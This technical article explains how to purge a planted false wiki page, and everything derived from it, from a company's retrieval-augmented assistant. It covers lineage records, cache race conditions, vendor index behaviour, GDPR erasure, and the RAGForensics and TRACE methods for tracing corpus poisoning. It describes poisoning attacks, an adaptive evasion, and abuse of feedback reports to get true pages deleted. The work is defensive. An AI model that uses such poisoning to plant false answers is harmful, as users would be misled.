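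A correct answer isn't enough for step 6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring deletion separately from task success, because a system can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences the result. The assistant might say "40 euros" even though the planted page is among the retrieved passages. The administrator should run each test question once with the semantic cache on, to check the stored answers, and once with it off, to check retrieval.

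Backups usually have to expire on their own, because removing one page from a finished backup is rarely practical. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it must keep the list of deleted pages for at least as long. Otherwise, restoring a three-week-old backup would bring back the 400-euro limit without anyone noticing.

### What the lineage record contains

A lineage record shows which passages, embeddings, summaries and cached answers came from which version of a document. For the planted page, it might look like this:

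| Item | Made from |
|---|---|
| Passages 1 to 3 | Wiki page 812, version 1 |
| Embeddings 1 to 3 | Passages 1 to 3 |
| Cached answer "400 euros" | Passage 2 and four passages from other pages |
| Monthly summary of common questions | That answer and 30 others |
| Welcome email for new employees | The monthly summary |

The welcome email is four steps away from the wiki page, and nobody would find it by searching for the page's identifier. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define the full set of items to remove as the lineage closure:

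Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

Φ is the set of deleted items, and Anc(o) is the set of everything that item o was derived from, directly or indirectly. The closure contains the deleted items and all their descendants, including the email.

Their paper concerns AI agents that write their own long-term memories, but a company assistant also has to decide which sources to record for each new text. Under what Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, the system records everything the model could read while writing. Under the attributed rule, it records only the most likely sources, which in their experiments were the three items with the most similar embeddings.

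The sound rule catches every answer that the planted page could have influenced through the prompt, because the page can't have influenced an answer unless it, or something derived from it, was in that answer's prompt. The attributed rule is less reliable because the model may have taken a detail from a passage that the rule didn't select.

Ameur and colleagues tested how much ordinary deletion leaves behind. They planted secrets, such as a door code, in public sets of long conversations and had language models write memories from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave a simulated attacker every stored file and the current encryption keys. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of their models, the results were:

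| Deletion method | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| Encrypt each item separately and destroy the message's key | 67 of 71 |
| Linera, their own method | 0 of 71 |

Destroying the key makes the original message unreadable but doesn't remove text derived from it. In the middle row, the attacker found the 67 secrets in memories that the model had written from that message.

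Linera builds the lineage into the encryption. It computes each derived item's key from the keys of all the items it came from:

k_o = HKDF(k_p₁ ‖ … ‖ k_pₘ ‖ F(S, t_o))

Here k_p₁ to k_pₘ are the keys of the sources, t_o is the item's label, S is the system's secret state, F is a function that turns a label into a key, and HKDF is a standard way of deriving one key from others. To delete a message, Linera changes S so that F can no longer produce that message's key. Every descendant's key then becomes impossible to compute, and the system doesn't have to find the descendants first.

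This also protects encrypted copies in backups, but only if the backups don't include an earlier version of S. The proof assumes that the attacker never sees the secret state from before the deletion.

### How much a deletion removes

The sound rule also removes text that the deleted source didn't affect. If the model read the planted page but answered "40 euros" anyway, the rule discards a correct answer. Ameur and colleagues give an estimate of how much goes. If a text has f original sources and the company deletes a random share p of all sources, the probability of losing the text is about:

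1 − (1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of sources removes about 4.9% of cached answers if each answer draws on five passages. A summary of 31 such answers, all drawn from different passages, depends on 155 sources, so the same deletion has a 79% chance of removing it. The experiments followed the same pattern. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns removed 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it extracted facts from four turns at a time.

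Deleting a cached answer does little harm, because the assistant can generate it again when someone next asks. Replacing a summary takes more work. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of what agents retain after deletion, one method removes every summary linked to the deleted record and rebuilds it from the surviving records. The test is designed with a complete log of which records each summary came from, so the paper presents this method as an ideal that real systems may not reach.

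*Stashbird* (2026), a memory system that stores facts as a graph, withholds outdated summaries from retrieval until it has regenerated them. When a source is deleted, the system keeps any fact that another source still supports. If the planted page were deleted, such a system would keep the fact that the company has a meal limit and drop the figure of 400 euros. If the attacker had planted a second page with the same figure, the figure would stay until someone found that page too.

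Many memory systems have much weaker deletion than this. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer for AI agents, and found that in version 2.2.1, deleting a memory copies its old text into a history table.

Research has also concentrated more on storing information than on removing it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects. Only 66 dealt with forgetting and 27 with rollback, or restoring an earlier state after something has gone wrong. They report that deletion in much of this work changes what is retrieved without erasing the information, so a deleted record can survive in texts derived from it. They estimated the counts from their own classification and don't claim the collection is complete.

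### Corrections as deletion and insertion

When the company raises its real limit from 40 to 50 euros, the handbook's editor replaces one number, but the retrieval system has to delete the old version and everything derived from it, then insert the new version. If it deletes first, an employee who asks in between gets no answer, and if it inserts first, the model may receive both limits and choose the old one. The system can avoid both problems by preparing the new passages in advance and switching from the old version to the new one in a single step.

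An insertion can also make older answers wrong even when they have no link to the edited page. Suppose the cache holds the answer "The handbook gives no separate limit for Lyon" and the company then publishes a page that sets one. The new page didn't exist when the assistant wrote the answer, so the lineage record can't connect them. *MemShift* (2026) points out this gap for any stored value defined by a condition, because the value depends on records that the writer never read. After each insertion, the system could look for cached questions similar to the new passages and clear their answers.

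*MemShift* also records which writer produced a derived memory and which version of its definition the writer used. For the monthly summary, this would mean storing the model's name and its instructions, because changing either can make the summary outdated even if no document has changed.

### Two timing problems

If nobody clears the cache, a 24-hour expiry can let it keep returning "400 euros" for almost a day after the page is deleted. If two employees an hour ask the question, about 48 could receive that answer.

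Expiry times add up when one cache feeds another. Suppose an intranet page displays the assistant's answers and keeps its own copies for 24 hours. If the page copies "400 euros" just before the first cache drops it, the answer can last almost 48 hours.

Clearing the cache immediately avoids this delay but can still fail if an answer is in progress:

| Time | Employee's request | Administrator's deletion |
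|---|---|---|
| 9:29:58 | Retrieves the planted page, version 1 | |
| 9:30:00 | The model is writing | Deletes the page |
| 9:30:01 | The model is writing | Clears its cached answers |
| 9:30:04 | Stores "400 euros" in the cache | |

The false answer was back in the cache three seconds after it was removed. It will now stay there for 24 hours, and the administrator has no reason to check again.

The remedy is to check document versions when storing the answer. The system notes the version of every document it retrieves and stores the answer only if

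v_now(d) = v_read(d) for every retrieved document d

The planted page no longer has a current version at 9:30:04, so the cache rejects the answer. The cache must check the version and store the answer in a single operation, or a deletion could happen between the two steps. The system should also generate a new answer for the waiting employee, because keeping "400 euros" out of the cache doesn't keep it off the screen.

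A cache can instead store the passages' version numbers with each answer and check them whenever someone asks a similar question. With five passages per answer, this adds at most five lookups per hit. The check catches the late answer and protects against a failed attempt to clear the cache, but it doesn't help with an answer that predates a relevant new page.

### Deletion in three products

Products differ in what they do when a document disappears from its source. The table describes three common products, based on their 2025 documentation. Their settings may have changed since.

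| Product | What removes a deleted file from the index | How the file can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search, reading from Azure Blob Storage | An indexing run that finds a deletion marker on the file | The operator hasn't set up deletion detection |
| Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | A sync after someone deletes the file | Nobody has run the sync yet |
| LangChain's indexing interface | An indexing run in "full" clean-up mode | The operator uses "incremental" mode |

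Azure AI Search finds new and changed files by their dates, but a deleted file has no date to check. The operator therefore has to mark the file as deleted and leave the marker there until the indexer has processed it. The documentation advises setting this up before the indexer's first run, because the indexer can't detect deletions made before the setup.

LangChain, a library for building applications with language models, records each passage's hash, its source and the time it was written. In incremental mode, it deletes the old passages when a page changes, but not when the page is removed from the source. Full mode deletes every passage missing from the latest import, so if an import failed halfway, LangChain would also delete the passages from pages it had not yet read.

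All three mechanisms work on the index, so if the company has built its own semantic cache in front of one of these products, it has to clear the cached answers itself.

### Finding the page behind a wrong answer

The procedure starts from a known page, but employees report wrong answers, so the administrator must first find the planted page. With a lineage record, the administrator can look up and read the five passages the assistant used to answer "400 euros". Without a record, or when hundreds of pages may be involved, a tracing method can narrow the search.

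*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the k closest passages and asks a language model about each one separately. The model judges whether the passage pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics sets the suspicious passages aside and retrieves replacements until it has k passages that don't support the wrong answer.

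The tests of RAGForensics used 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set, with GPT-4o-mini and k = 5. The table gives results for black-box PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question. The first percentage in each cell is the share of honest passages wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of planted passages missed.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
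|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0.8% / 0.0% | 2.4% / 2.8% | 2.3% / 0.8% |
| Ask the model which passages it used | 0.0% / 19.4% | 2.6% / 22.5% | 0.0% / 33.3% |
| Match keywords from separate answers | 7.6% / 23.9% | 6.7% / 37.8% | 18.1% / 28.7% |

Across all three attacks, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of honest passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. A lineage record based on the model's own account of its sources would have left out between a fifth and a third of the planted passages (second row), so it is safer to record everything in the prompt.

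Attackers who knew about RAGForensics did only slightly better. When Zhang and colleagues added the correct answer to the planted text to make it look harmless, the highest error rates rose to 4.3% for false flags and 4.7% for misses. DenialRAG, which also mentions the correct answer, appeared after these tests.

The administrator still needs to read the flagged passages before deleting them. At a false-flag rate of 2.7%, RAGForensics would flag at least one of five legitimate passages about 13% of the time if the errors are independent. False reports are a greater danger because an attacker could use the feedback button to get legitimate pages deleted. If someone reports the correct answer, "40 euros", as wrong, RAGForensics will look for passages that support 40 euros and could flag the handbook. A person must therefore first confirm that the reported answer is wrong.

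Some wrong answers come from the model's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it. The repeated question has to bypass the semantic cache. Otherwise the cache will return the old answer, and an attack will look like an ordinary error. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers rather than one the attacker chose. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) proposes another tracing method, RAGOrigin, which gives each candidate passage a responsibility score and adjusts the cut-off score for each case.

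### Tracing influential words before the answer

RAGForensics depends on somebody noticing the mistake. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, which runs before the model answers. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the probability of the model writing a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:".

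Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖₂

The gradient ∇ measures how much the log probability of y would change if a token's embedding xᵢ changed slightly. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and keeps the phrases that recur in several passages. It then repeats the test with each phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential tokens still recur across passages. If five planted pages all give the limit as 400 euros, "400" should be among the phrases it finds.

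TRACE's results depend heavily on its recurrence thresholds. A balanced setting detected about 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 7.7%. A more sensitive one detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, but the comparison includes no false alarm rates for either method. Chen and colleagues also ran RAGForensics with much smaller models than GPT-4o-mini.

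The method can raise a false alarm when clean passages agree with each other. In 17 test cases where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. The handbook, the onboarding guide and the FAQ could cause a false alarm simply because they all give the limit as 40 euros. The method would probably miss the original 400-euro page, because a single planted page has no other page to agree with. Chen and colleagues say that single-page attacks are outside the method's tested scope.

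If one question in 1,000 retrieves poisoned passages, the balanced setting produces about 150 false alarms for every correct one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it for initial screening, followed by another check. It also needs access to the model's gradients, which commercial services don't normally provide.

### What GDPR Article 17 requires

A company can choose how thoroughly to delete a false meal limit, but it may be legally required to erase personal data on a page. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. The exceptions include data that the organisation needs for a legal claim, which might allow a company to keep a copy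 of a planted page as evidence against its author.

If an organisation has made the data public and must erase it, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies removed. A company that accidentally published personal data on GitHub might therefore have to contact Microsoft about Bing's copies as well as make the repository private.

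The article doesn't mention embeddings, indexes or caches, so whether it applies to them depends on whether they contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered names from soft-deleted embeddings, which is good evidence that some embeddings do. A cached answer or summary that names someone more clearly contains personal data.

Chakraborttii and colleagues go further and write that the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 5/2019 require erasure to be verifiable and irreversible, so hiding records from queries isn't enough. The guidelines are weak support for this claim. They cover requests to remove search results about a person. Under them, a search engine that removes a result can ordinarily keep the data in its index and cache, and is expected to erase the data fully from its index only in exceptional cases.

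That approach suits a search engine that links to someone else's page, but it doesn't establish that a company may keep embeddings of data it has agreed to erase. The argument against soft deletion is stronger when it is based on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR and on the regulation's separate rule against keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.
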